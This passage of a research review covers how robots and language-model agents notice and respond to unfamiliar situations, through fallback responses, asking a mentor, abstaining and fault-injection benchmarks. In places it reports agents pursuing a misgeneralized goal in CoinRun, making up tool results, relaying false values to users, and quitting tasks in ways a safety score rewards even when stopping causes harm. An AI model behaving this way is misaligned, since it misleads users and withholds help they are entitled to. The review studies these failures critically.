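| Obstruction it can get around | 20 | 15 | 11 |
| Moving obstacle close by | 18 | 17 | 11 |

For black images and dead ends, "handled" means the robot correctly asked for help. For the other two problems, it means the robot recovered by itself.

Detection was identical, so the difference came from the response. With moving obstacles, the robot handled 17 of the 18 cases it detected when it used the location and 11 of 18 when it did not. If every detection came in time, *s* in the rescue-rate formula rose from 61% to 94% while *d* stayed the same. Twenty trials are too few to be conclusive for any single problem, but the totals across the last three rows were 51 out of 60 with the location and 37 out of 60 without it, and chance is unlikely to explain that gap.

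In some of the failures with obstructions, the detector highlighted the wrong part of the image and steered the robot back into the spot it was trying to leave. In a longer demonstration, the robot completed a 300-metre route through a cluttered plaza and a park without human help, recovering from three problems.

### One alarm, four responses

Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) compared responses more directly in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*. Their simulated robot arm carries an object past a charged battery. A conductive object close to both terminals at once can cause a short circuit. An alarm goes off when the next movement would bring the object too close, and the researchers varied the response to that alarm. They counted an approach as dangerous if the object came within 20 millimetres of both terminals. Each row covers 192 episodes.

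| Response to the alarm | Task completed | Dangerous approach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 26.9% |
| Hold still | 14.6% | 3.6% |
| Move away from the terminals | 42.7% | 1.6% |
| Small correction, calculated | 46.9% | 14.1% |
| Small correction, from a fixed list | 50.0% | 21.9% |

Moving away prevented most of the danger with little effect on task performance. Holding still was about as safe, but the arm completed only a third as many tasks. The system overrode 21% of the arm's movements when holding still, compared with 2% when moving away, probably because the arm kept attempting the same forbidden movement. Small corrections left the object near the danger zone, where the next movement could carry it inside.

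### What each response needs

Halting works if the situation stays safe when the robot does nothing. Halting couldn't save most of the moving boxes in Haider and colleagues' test, and a drone cannot simply switch off its motors in flight. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a robot that may have to set down the mug it is carrying before it can stop safely, which requires a suitable surface and a clear path to it.

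To return to a familiar state, a robot needs a record of how it reached its current state and a route back that is still open. InFeR can retrace its steps, but somebody may have walked into the space behind it. Retracing its movements also may not undo a robot's effects on its surroundings. For example, if a robot arm has dropped a pot, returning the arm to its earlier position leaves the pot on the floor.

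Moving away from danger depends on knowing where it is. Cao and colleagues' system normally received exact measurements from the simulator. When they introduced typical errors of 20 millimetres in the positions of the terminals, dangerous approaches rose from 1.6% to 9.4% under one version of the alarm rule. Errors of only 10 millimetres in the size of the object raised the rate to 12%, because underestimating the object's size makes every distance look safer than it is.

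A new plan takes time to produce and requires a way to tell whether it is safe. Hodge and colleagues describe FORTRESS, which uses large AI models to devise fallback plans while a mobile robot is moving. It accepts plans that stay away from known failure states, so it offers less protection against unrecorded kinds of failure.

A stronger controller helps only if it can handle the situation that the weaker one could not. In Chen's experiment, the larger model failed in 68% of the cases where the small model failed, even when it had control from the start. The stronger controller also needs working sensors, and *Physical AI* warns that a shared sensor fault can disable both the main system and its fallback. For example, if the camera images go black, switching to a second model that uses the same cameras does not help.

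Developers can combine responses. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes a fixed order: stop, reverse to the last state with an acceptable action, replan, then call a human. It recommends reporting how often the robot uses each response alongside its collision rate, because a robot that stays safe only by constantly stopping is not useful.

### Simulated hazards and uncounted harm

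Most of these figures come from simulations. The main exception is InFeR, which was tested in the real world on four kinds of problem. The researchers chose the problems themselves, as in Haider and colleagues' test. They also knew in advance what a good response would be, as Sinha and colleagues did when they gave their drone a set of safe landing places. Someone who deploys a robot may not know in advance what problems it will meet or how it should respond.

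Most of the experiments also measure task recovery rather than rescue. AEGIS counts an episode as recovered if the arm completes its task, even if it knocks something over on the way, and counts a safe stop as a failure. InFeR's results include the number of problems handled and the time taken, but not how often the robot touched a person or an obstacle. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, finds that conventional benchmarks typically report only final success, not when or why a run went wrong. Readers can't tell from such results whether a warning came in time.

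In one simulation from *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (2026), a robot moves a dripping steak. All the existing methods completed the task every time, but they did so by entering the hazard zone. Cao and colleagues recorded dangerous approaches separately from completed tasks. If they had recorded only completed tasks, the response that left the most danger would have looked best.

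## Stopping and asking for help: proofs and experiments

An agent can stop or ask for help even when nobody has planned a response to an unfamiliar situation. Benjamin Plaut of the University of California, Berkeley, and several co-authors have studied both responses in mathematical models and experiments.

### A mentor who answers before the agent acts

Most learning theory assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake, so it can try everything and keep what works. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop this assumption. In their model, at each of T steps, an agent receives a list x of n numbers describing its situation. It then either chooses an action itself or asks a mentor and takes the mentor's action.

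Each action has a payoff μ between 0 and 1. This is the chance of getting through the step without a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, if none has happened so far. Multiplying the payoffs of all T steps gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's chance minus its own:

regret = μ₁(mentor) × … × μ_T(mentor) − μ₁(agent) × … × μ_T(agent)

If the mentor would avoid catastrophe 99% of the time and the agent avoids it 96% of the time, the regret is 0.03. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers. It never sees the payoffs, just as a driver who gets through a junction unhurt doesn't learn how likely a crash was.

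The model assumes that advice carries over between similar situations, which Plaut and colleagues call *local generalization*. If π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, then for any two inputs x and x′:

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

Using the mentor's advice for x′ in situation x therefore adds a risk of at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a fixed number.

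This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that asks on an ever smaller share of steps can still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would certainly avoid one. Their worst case divides the range of inputs into many narrow sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other slightly risky, and advice about one section reveals nothing about the next. An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess adds a tiny risk, and over enough steps these risks make a catastrophe nearly certain.

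The guarantee also requires that the mentor follow a rule from a known family simple enough for an agent to learn when mistakes are harmless. (Technically, the family has finite Littlestone dimension, or it has finite VC dimension and the inputs are not too concentrated.) Under this assumption, Plaut and colleagues give a method for which the expected regret and the share of steps where the agent asks a question both fall towards zero as T grows.

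### Why rare questions can be enough

The agent keeps a set of candidate rules for what the mentor would do. It asks the mentor at random moments and gives less weight to the rules that predicted the wrong answer. Before it follows a rule, it looks for the most similar earlier input on which the mentor chose the action the rule recommends. If that input differs from the current one by more than a set threshold, the agent treats the situation as unfamiliar and asks the mentor.

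The first part limits how many mistakes the agent makes, where a mistake is any action that differs from the mentor's. The second limits how much harm each mistake does. The table shows the published bounds when the input is a single number (n = 1), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Steps | Mistakes | Added risk per mistake | Total added risk | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
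| 1 million | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 trillion | 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 1% |

The agent makes more mistakes over a longer run, but it also uses a stricter similarity threshold, so each mistake does far less harm and the total risk falls.

The bounds become much weaker as the description of a situation gets longer. When ten numbers describe a situation instead of one, the same calculation allows the agent to ask for help on about 72% of a million steps, and a camera image contains many thousands of numbers.

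An agent can avoid catastrophe and still do its job badly. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the guarantee to earning reward in a world where one action can permanently close off good options. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and lives with the results of his own choices, so an agent that falls into a trap on its first step gets no credit for doing its best inside it. With their method, the agent's average shortfall per step against the mentor and its rate of questions both go to zero over time. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because the agent has to measure the distance between situations perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect OOD detector.

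In both papers, the mentor supplies the rescue. Both assume that the mentor always answers before the agent has to act and that the situation does not get worse in the meantime. In the rescue-rate formula, this sets *a*, the chance that a response follows a timely warning, to 1, while *s*, the chance that the response works, depends on the mentor's judgement. The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but the agent is only guaranteed to do almost as well as the mentor. The assumption of a timely answer may hold for a software agent that can wait for approval, but not for the delivery van.

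### A fallback that is always safe

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) consider an agent that has nobody to ask for help. At each step, it can *commit* (follow the policy it learned in training) or *abstain*. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Abstaining always earns 0, and the agent learns nothing about what committing would have done.

In the model, one point in the input space is completely familiar, and an input's unfamiliarity is its distance from that point. The reward for committing is positive at the familiar point and changes by at most L per unit of distance. The inputs come independently from one fixed distribution.

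Liaw and Plaut first prove two limits. An agent that commits on its first input without checking how unfamiliar it is can have an infinite expected loss, if extreme inputs are common enough. But if every input is extremely unfamiliar, the agent has no safe way to find out whether its policy works there, and no method can guarantee that its average regret per step will shrink to zero. (Regret here is the gap between the agent's reward and that of the better choice at each step.)

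Their method works between these limits:

1. The agent draws a trusted region around the familiar point, with a radius equal to the natural logarithm of T. For a million steps, the radius is about 14.
2. It always abstains outside this region.
3. It divides the region into small cells and commits in each one until the results show that committing there does harm. From then on, it abstains in that cell.

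The agent makes harmful mistakes inside the region, but the harm is limited. If L is 1, an agent that makes a mistake at a distance of 14 loses less than 14 points, which is tiny when averaged over a run of a million steps. The average regret per step therefore goes to zero.

This is a weaker kind of safety than the word "irreparable" suggests. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that any error in their model stops being catastrophic if the run is long enough, but a van killing a pedestrian is catastrophic however long the run is. The agent also needs to know L in advance, and the assumption that rewards change gradually fails at a cliff edge, where one more step can change the reward sharply.

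Here the rescue comes from the assumption that abstaining earns 0 on every input, however strange. Harm from inaction cannot occur in the model.

### CoinRun: asking after the mistake

In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) moved the coin to random places, and the trained agent still headed for the right-hand wall, often jumping over the coin on the way. It had learned to go right rather than to get the coin. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, which means that an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

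The agent could ask for help at any step, and a second agent trained on the moved coins would then choose the action. Trinh and colleagues tried five rules for asking, all based on how unsure the agent was about its next action, on 1,000 levels. With every rule, the agent collected more coins than it did alone, even when it asked few questions. But it mostly asked when it reached the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin. It rarely asked when it came to the coin, although the change was in the coin's position.

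Asking at random beat all five rules with the same number of questions, probably because some of the random questions came early in the level. A detector that looked for unusual patterns in the agent's internal activations did only about as well as random asking.

To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two decision rules on the test levels, which a developer could not do for a truly unfamiliar situation. One rule used the game's images and triggered requests for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other used only the agent's internal activations and triggered requests less often with the coin present (6.1% of steps) than without it (13.4%). These requests tended to come near ledges, where the coin often was. The activations apparently contained no usable information about the coin, because the agent had never needed any to succeed in training.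 If so, a detector based on them could not have reacted to the coin at any threshold.

Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a 2026 follow-up by Czempin and colleagues in which an agent that asks for help hands over control for the rest of the level. Two simple rules did best. Under the first, the agent asked when its most likely action had a low probability. Under the second, it asked with a small fixed chance at every step. The second rule works like a time limit, since an agent that has missed the coin stays in the level longer and has more chances to ask. Plaut points out that this rule succeeds only because running to the wall does no harm in this game. Two detectors more elaborate than these rules did no better than picking levels to hand over at random.

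Asking for help at random is hard to beat in other settings too. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 simulated environments, including mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks. No method performed best in more than three environments, and random asking beat more sophisticated methods in several. Rules based on the agent's action probabilities did significantly better than a detector of unfamiliar inputs in 10 of the 19. Every expert was a program, and every question carried the same penalty, so the results don't show how the methods would work with a tired or busy human.

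### Telling language-model agents that they may quit

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested stopping with 12 language models on 144 tasks. The tasks came from ToolEmu, a test system in which a language model simulates tools such as a bank account or a smart lock. The instructions were innocent but left out something important. In one example, a user wants to send all his Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

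Each model did every task under three prompts. The first did not mention quitting. The second added that the agent could quit at any time. The third required it to quit in certain situations, such as when it could not rule out bad consequences for any of its next actions. In the Bitcoin example, the agent sent the money to the first address under the first prompt. Under the second, it noticed the ambiguity but sent the money anyway. Under the third, it stopped and asked which address to use.

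A language model scored each run for safety and helpfulness on scales from 0 to 3. Just offering the option to quit raised safety by 0.17 on average. The stricter instructions raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The table shows the effect of the stricter instructions on five of the models, all of which are now dated.

| Model | Tasks quit | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
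| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 |

The average slightly understates how much quitting reduced helpfulness. Among the six proprietary models, which quit most often, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by about 0.10. Among the six open-weight models, most of which rarely quit, safety rose by only 0.15 and helpfulness rose by 0.04. The gain in safety still outweighs the loss in helpfulness, though most models started with a helpfulness score of about 1 out of 3, which left little room for it to fall.

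The safety score also favors agents that quit. It counts only the risky tool calls an agent makes, so an agent that quits before calling any tool gets a 3. If all of Claude 4 Sonnet's quits scored 3, they would account for 2.17 of its 2.22 points. The score is therefore a fair measure of the harm an agent avoided causing, but it doesn't include any harm that followed because the agent stopped.

Plaut also mentions that the experiment had no prompt that asked only for care. The strict prompt tells the agent to be careful as well as to quit, so some of the improvement may have come from the instruction to be careful.

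### Asking early, and about the right thing

A request for help is most useful before the agent has done anything irreversible. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a trade-off in timing, where waiting gives the agent more evidence about whether it needs help but also risks an action that can't be undone. The survey therefore recommends judging uncertainty measures partly by their *earliness*, meaning whether they trigger while recovery is still possible. The CoinRun agent's uncertainty about its next action would score badly on earliness.

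One approach is to have the agent keep estimating its own chance of success. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a smaller model updates this estimate as it works and hands over to a stronger model when the expected benefit outweighs the cost. A simple version of such a rule is to hand over when

(q − p) × V > c

where p and q are the smaller and the stronger model's chances of success, V is the value of success and c is the cost of handing over. If q is 0.95 and c is a quarter of V, the smaller model should hand over whenever p is below 0.7.

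The rule fails if the estimates are wrong. Suppose a model reports a confidence of 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. It will never hand over, although a threshold of 0.85 would separate its right and wrong answers perfectly. Plaut and two colleagues found a milder form of this problem in language models trained for chat. Across 15 models and five sets of multiple-choice questions, the models' probabilities predicted which answers were correct, but those of the chat models did not match how often they were right. Developers may therefore do better by setting the threshold from past results than by trusting the model's confidence. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* confirms the predicted gains and the predicted failure in simulations, but leaves open whether current language models are calibrated well enough to achieve the gains.

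An agent also has to know what to ask. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), human annotators took tasks such as fixing bugs in large software projects and removed or obscured three to five essential facts in each. The agent can question a simulated human, who answers only questions that target one of the missing facts. An agent that asks "Is there anything else I should know?" gets no help. This makes the test harder than CoinRun, where the expert takes over regardless of why the agent asked for help.

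### When stopping is not rescue

Stopping works when the harm would come from the agent's own next action, as with the Bitcoin transfer. If the harm comes from elsewhere, stopping may be the same as doing nothing. In that case *s* equals *u* and even a perfect detector makes no difference, as with most of the moving boxes in the robot-arm test.

Bonagiri and colleagues give a security incident as an example of when an agent needs to be able to pause, because most available actions are risky. But if an intruder is copying 200 customer records a minute and a human takes 15 minutes to respond, the intruder will copy another 3,000 after the agent quits and waits for help. Disconnecting the server might be the safer fallback, although it also closes the online shop.

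ToolEmu includes simulated tools for dispatching emergency services and controlling traffic. Under its scoring rules, an agent that is given an incomplete address for a heart attack patient and quits would get full marks for safety. It might be better to send an ambulance to the right street and ask for the house number while it is on its way.

For Plaut, abstaining can mean following any fallback policy known to be safe, not just doing nothing, and an agent can do this while it waits for human help. This combines the two sets of proofs, but somebody still has to find a fallback that stays safe until help arrives. For an agent in charge of a moving vehicle or a patient's medication, the right fallback depends on the situation, which the agent may have misunderstood.

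### How many people it takes to answer

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each asks for help once every two hours. That makes 500 requests an hour. If each request takes three minutes to handle, they add up to 1,500 minutes of work, enough to keep 25 people fully busy. The company needs more than 25, because a team with no spare time can never clear a backlog. With 32 people, each would be busy about 78% of the time.

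This calculation assumes that the agents run into trouble independently, but a power cut that turns off every traffic light in a city could confuse a fleet of driverless taxis all at once. If each of the 1,000 agents asked for help every ten minutes instead of every two hours, the company would need 300 people to keep up.

Even a single burst causes long delays. If all 1,000 agents ask for help at once, 32 people can answer 640 requests in the first hour, and the last agent in the queue waits just over an hour and a half. If ordinary requests keep arriving at the usual rate, the backlog takes about seven hours to clear.

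The proofs don't rule out such bursts. They limit how many questions one agent asks over its whole run, so 1,000 agents could all stay within the limit and still ask in the same minute. They also assume that the mentor answers every question before the agent acts. In a burst, an agent at the back of the queue would need a fallback that stays safe for an hour and a half. Plaut argues that developers should not deploy agents in high-stakes settings unless they can supervise them at least partly, but expects commercial pressure to lead some developers to deploy them without supervision.

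## Experiments on language-model agents: whether those that notice also recover

Language-model agents often run with nobody available to answer questions. When a tool fails halfway through a task, the agent has to notice, choose another course and still finish the task. Most benchmarks record only whether it finished. Several studies from 2026 score these steps separately, which makes it possible to examine whether an agent that notices a problem is more likely to recover from it.

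### Faulty tools as a stand-in for unfamiliar situations

The usual method is fault injection, which is also used to test fault-tolerant computers. A language-model agent acts by sending requests to tools and reading the replies, and the researcher puts a layer of software between the agent and the tools. The layer passes most replies through unchanged, but at a chosen point it returns either an error message or a silent fault, which is a false reply in the usual format. For example, a flight-booking tool might give a price of £80 for a seat that costs £120. The researcher can give every model the same fault.

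A tool fault differs from an unfamiliar situation. Language models are trained on many error messages, so a timeout is a routine problem with a well-known remedy, which is to try again. An agent can also meet an unfamiliar situation while all its equipment is working, as the van did when it encountered the man in the tree costume.

*Bench2Robust* (2026) argues that developers usually train agents with reliable tools, so tool failures in real use are at least new to the agent. This is the reason for using them as a stand-in for unfamiliar situations. The paper compared agents with and without tool failures in 70 combinations of model and task set, and the failures lowered performance in 69 of them, by up to 46.7 percentage points. But as with the disturbances in the robot-arm test, researchers can only inject faults they have thought of.

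### Four faults, with noticing scored separately

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated settings such as a file system, a travel agency and a car's controls. The models, all now dated, formed three pairs from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. One model in each pair was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it acts. Each trial had either no fault or one of these four:

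- Timeout: an error message reports that the tool took too long.
- Missing tool: an error message reports that the tool is unavailable.
- Renamed parameter: the tool rejects the call because it doesn't recognise one of the inputs.
- Silent fault: the call succeeds but the reply is wrong, for example a number that is 20% to 60% off or a list with an item missing.

There were 1,920 trials. Kraishan analysed 1,694 of them, leaving out those in which the fault never occurred, usually because the agent didn't call the affected tool. Each trial got three separate scores:

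- Noticing: a second language model read the tool's reply and the agent's next message, and judged whether the agent had treated the reply as a problem. It did not know which trials contained faults.
- Replanning: the agent's next action differed from the one that had failed.
- Recovery: the simulated environment ended in the same state as when the same model did the same task without a fault.

| Condition | Noticed | Recovered |
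|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Silent fault | 58.8% | 60.4% |
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |

Agents treated 91.3% of the explicit errors as problems. The rate was almost identical for all three kinds of error, although each calls for a different response, so agents seem to react mainly to the presence of an error message. Without an error message, the rate fell by 32 percentage points.

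Agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials where the tool had worked correctly. Some of the reports in the silent-fault trials were probably false alarms too. If agents raise false alarms at the same rate whether or not the reply is wrong, they noticed only about 44% of silent faults, since 26.8% + 0.44 × 73.2% is about 59%. The same correction lowers the figure for explicit errors only to about 88%.

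### Why reasoning models noticed less and replanned more

Reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts but replanned 10.4 points more often. They recovered 2.4 points less often, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The contrast was clearest in the Qwen pair, where the reasoning model noticed 67.5% of faults, compared with 84.0% for the other model, but replanned in 92.6% of trials, compared with 74.8%.

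Kraishan suggests that long deliberation helps a model think of another course of action more than it helps it check what a tool has returned. The scoring may also explain the result, in two less interesting ways. A reasoning model may spot the problem in its private deliberation and change course without mentioning it, which would count as replanning without noticing. Replanning is also defined so broadly that an agent counts as having replanned if it accepts a wrong fuel reading and simply moves on to the next step, because that step is a different action. Under the same definition, an agent that sensibly repeats a call after a timeout doesn't count as having replanned.

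The result at least gives developers a reason not to assume that a reasoning model will be safer when tools fail. But three pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and one of the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so those calls never ran.

### Why equal recovery rates mislead

Agents recovered in 55.6% of trials where they noticed the fault and 55.7% of trials where they did not, so at face value, noticing made no difference to recovery.

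However, the two groups contain different mixes of faults. By a rough count from the published rates, silent faults make up about two thirds of the trials in which the agent noticed nothing, but a fifth of the others. Silent faults did little damage to the final state, while missing tools did the most and were nearly always noticed. If noticing had no effect, this difference in faults would give recovery rates of about 55% with noticing and 58% without. The actual rates were equal, so for a given type of fault, noticing went with somewhat better recovery.

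Kraishan reports an odds ratio of 1.51 for recovery when an agent notices a fault compared with when it misses one, with fault type held fixed. The odds are the chance of recovery divided by the chance of no recovery, so an agent with a 55% chance of recovering when it misses a fault would have about a 65% chance when it notices. This effect is larger than adjusting for the mix of faults alone would show, probably because the analysis also accounted for differences in task difficulty.

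When the model was also held fixed, the odds ratio fell to 1.29, which would raise a recovery rate of 55% to about 61%. A link of this size could easily be due to chance. Part of the first figure therefore reflects differences between models, since those that notice more faults also tend to recover more often. The Claude model without reasoning noticed 88% of faults in the paired trials, and when run twice without a fault, it reached the same final state in 84% of cases. The Qwen reasoning model noticed 68% of faults and reached the same final state in 42% of cases. Claude would score better on both noticing and recovery even if noticing a fault did not help it recover.

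Noticing a fault could also do little to raise the recovery score. Two runs without faults ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so even an agent that dealt perfectly with every fault would score about 63%. Timeouts, renamed parameters and silent faults each lowered the score by only three or four points. The missing tool was the only fault that clearly lowered recovery, but agents overlooked it in only about 24 trials, too few to show whether noticing it helped.

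### Wrong values that reach the user

The recovery score compares final states, and a silent fault in this experiment changed only what the agent read. Suppose a user asks how much fuel is left. The car has 10 litres, but the fault changes the reply to 15, and the agent passes this on. The simulated car ends in the same state as it would have without the fault, so the trial counts as a recovery even if the user relies on the wrong figure and runs out of fuel.

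The final-state score does detect when an agent changes the environment based on a false value, for example by buying the wrong number of shares. But many agents mostly look things up and report back. For them, the score can miss most of the harm from silent faults, and the 60.4% recovery rate is a poor measure of how many users would have received false information.

Comparing final states with and without the fault can also count a failure as a recovery. If a model leaves a task unfinished in the same way in both runs, the final states match and the run counts as recovered. This design avoids attributing a model's general incompetence to the fault, but a "recovered" run may still have left the task unfinished.

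### Temporary and permanent faults

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced ToolMaze, a benchmark that also varies how long a fault lasts. Each of its 400 tasks has a normal version and four faulty ones. A temporary fault affects one call, so trying again works. A permanent fault affects every later call to that tool, so the agent has to find another route or, if there isn't one, give up gracefully. ToolMaze counts giving up when there is no other route as recovery, so its measure is closer to rescue than those of most benchmarks.

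The recovery rate includes only runs in which the agent actually met the fault. Averaged over nine models, which had received a warning that tools might fail, the rates work out as follows:

| | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 81% | 38% |
| Silent fault | 28% | 18% |

Recovery was on average 37 percentage points lower for silent faults. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to agents trusting corrupted replies too much, but ToolMaze does not separately measure whether agents noticed the fault, so some may have suspected the reply and then failed to find a way around it.

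The top row is more informative about the response. If these agents noticed explicit errors about as often as Kraishan's did, nearly all of them in both columns knew something was wrong. Yet they recovered less than half as often when retrying was not enough as when it was. In the rescue-rate formula, the chance *s* that the response works can evidently be low even when the problem is obvious.

The warning itself helped a great deal with silent faults. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 7% of tasks with a temporary silent fault under the standard instructions and 43% with the warning. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 6% and 28%. When there was no fault, both models completed more than 70% of tasks, so the warning made up only part of the loss.

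Kraishan also tried instructing the agent to check briefly whether each result was what it expected. With the Claude pair, this changed neither noticing nor recovery. Unlike this instruction, the ToolMaze warning also outlined what to do about a failure, so it may have worked by improving the agent's response, its noticing or both.

### A finding that its author withdrew

The most direct claim that noticing and recovering are separate abilities came from AgentProp-Bench, a benchmark that feeds false information into an agent's tool calls. An early version of the paper reported that, across nine models, how often a model rejected bad input had almost no relation to how often it recovered. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) cites this result as support for treating noticing and recovering separately.

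The revised paper, Gurram (2026), *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, withdraws that finding because the "rejection" score had mostly measured whether an agent called a tool at all. Gemini 2.0 Flash had appeared to reject 95% of the false inputs because it usually wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same message, and the test software accepted the answer without running the call. Since the tool never ran in those cases, it could not mislead the model, which often made up the result instead.

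Gurram replaced the old analysis with a paired test in which seven models did the same tasks twice. In one run, the software changed one detail of the agent's first tool call after the agent had written it, such as replacing London with Manchester in a weather request. The share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% without the change to 74.5% with it. In runs where the agent made at least one tool call and every call had a valid format, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%.

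Recovery here means seeing that the reply concerns the wrong city and asking again. Gurram describes this as rare, which may be slightly too pessimistic, because in the runs with only valid calls, about a third of the tasks that the agent could do without the fault still ended correctly. The new test records only how the task ended, so it doesn't distinguish an agent that overlooked the wrong city from one that saw it and didn't ask again. AgentProp-Bench therefore no longer provides evidence for or against a link between noticing and recovery.

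### Diagnosis and repair

*ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) is a benchmark of 10,626 cases in which a model is given a half-finished plan that contains a mistake, such as two steps in the wrong order or a missing tool call. The model has to explain what went wrong and write a new plan. Another language model scores the diagnosis and most of the replanning, each out of 100. The table shows five of the 17 model versions tested, on cases where the mistake was recent.

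| Model | Diagnosis | Replanning | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81.8 | 41.2 | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | 55.2 | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.4 | 58.2 | 94.1% |
| GLM 4.6 | 55.9 | 47.8 | 93.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.2 | 29.8 | 89.3% |

Guan and colleagues conclude that models are better at finding errors than at repairing plans. But diagnosis and replanning have different scoring criteria, so a model that scores 80 on diagnosis and 40 on replanning is not necessarily twice as good at diagnosis.

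Comparing the models' rankings avoids this difficulty. Across all 17 models, the rank correlation between diagnosis and replanning scores is about 0.67, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. So models that diagnose well also tend to replan well, with some large exceptions. GPT-5.2 ranked first in diagnosis but eleventh in replanning, while GLM 4.6 ranked fifteenth in diagnosis and eighth in replanning. The correlation may be somewhat inflated because the same judge scored both tasks.

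Even models with poor replanning scores completed about nine tasks in ten. The score penalizes unnecessary changes and extra rounds of work, so a model with a clumsy plan could score poorly and still reach the goal. Extra attempts only took more time in this simulation, but they may do harm when an agent makes payments or sends emails.

The test also prompts the model to reflect on what went wrong before it continues. A model that can diagnose a mistake when asked may still miss it while working on a task.

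### Recognising a crisis without giving the number

An agent's response to a problem can fail even when it requires only one sentence. PatientAgentBench, by Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026) at Amazon, tests agents that talk to patients, book appointments and order repeat prescriptions. Ten models each held 1,200 conversations with simulated patients. Two of them, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also scored all the transcripts, including their own.

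In some conversations the patient mentioned suicidal thoughts. The most common safety failure was recognising this but not giving the number of a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States. This omission accounted for most of the lowest safety scores among the weakest agents. The strongest agents rarely got such a score, but when they did, the omission was almost always the reason.

These agents resemble the ward staff who wrote an alarming reading on the chart but did not call the response team. Giving a phone number takes no rare skill, so the agents' weakness is in acting on a danger they have recognised. Vatanparvar and colleagues recommend building the crisis line into the system as a fixed rule, so that providing the number doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

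It is less clear how often agents recognised the danger and then failed to act. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers report that the weakest agents "miss most" explicit mentions of suicidal thoughts, but they seem to treat giving the crisis number as the sign of detection. An agent that expressed concern but gave no number could therefore be counted as recognising the danger in one part of the paper and missing it in another. The scorers were also stricter than human clinicians by almost a full point on the five-point safety scale.

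### Mistakes that agents make by themselves

Two other studies looked at errors that arose naturally instead of injected faults. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors, such as typing into the wrong box, by agents that operate websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 of them (52%) without outside help. In 172 of these recoveries, almost a quarter, the agent showed no visible sign of having recognised the error. For example, an agent may keep switching between two product pages to no purpose and then pick the right product.

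Recovery without noticing corresponds to *u* in the rescue-rate formula, the chance that things turn out well without a response. Duan and colleagues argue that an outside monitor should hold back when an agent is likely to recover by itself. That is reasonable for a wrong click on a web page, but waiting is far more harmful if the next click sends money.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, report much worse results from 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, evidence in the record contradicted the mistaken belief before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error.

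That last result is less damning than it sounds, because the study included only failed runs. A team that noticed and corrected a mistake would probably have finished its task and been left out of the sample. The finding that evidence was often available but unused is more reliable, though it also describes only failed runs and depends on another language model's reading of each transcript.

### Noticing is not assigned at random

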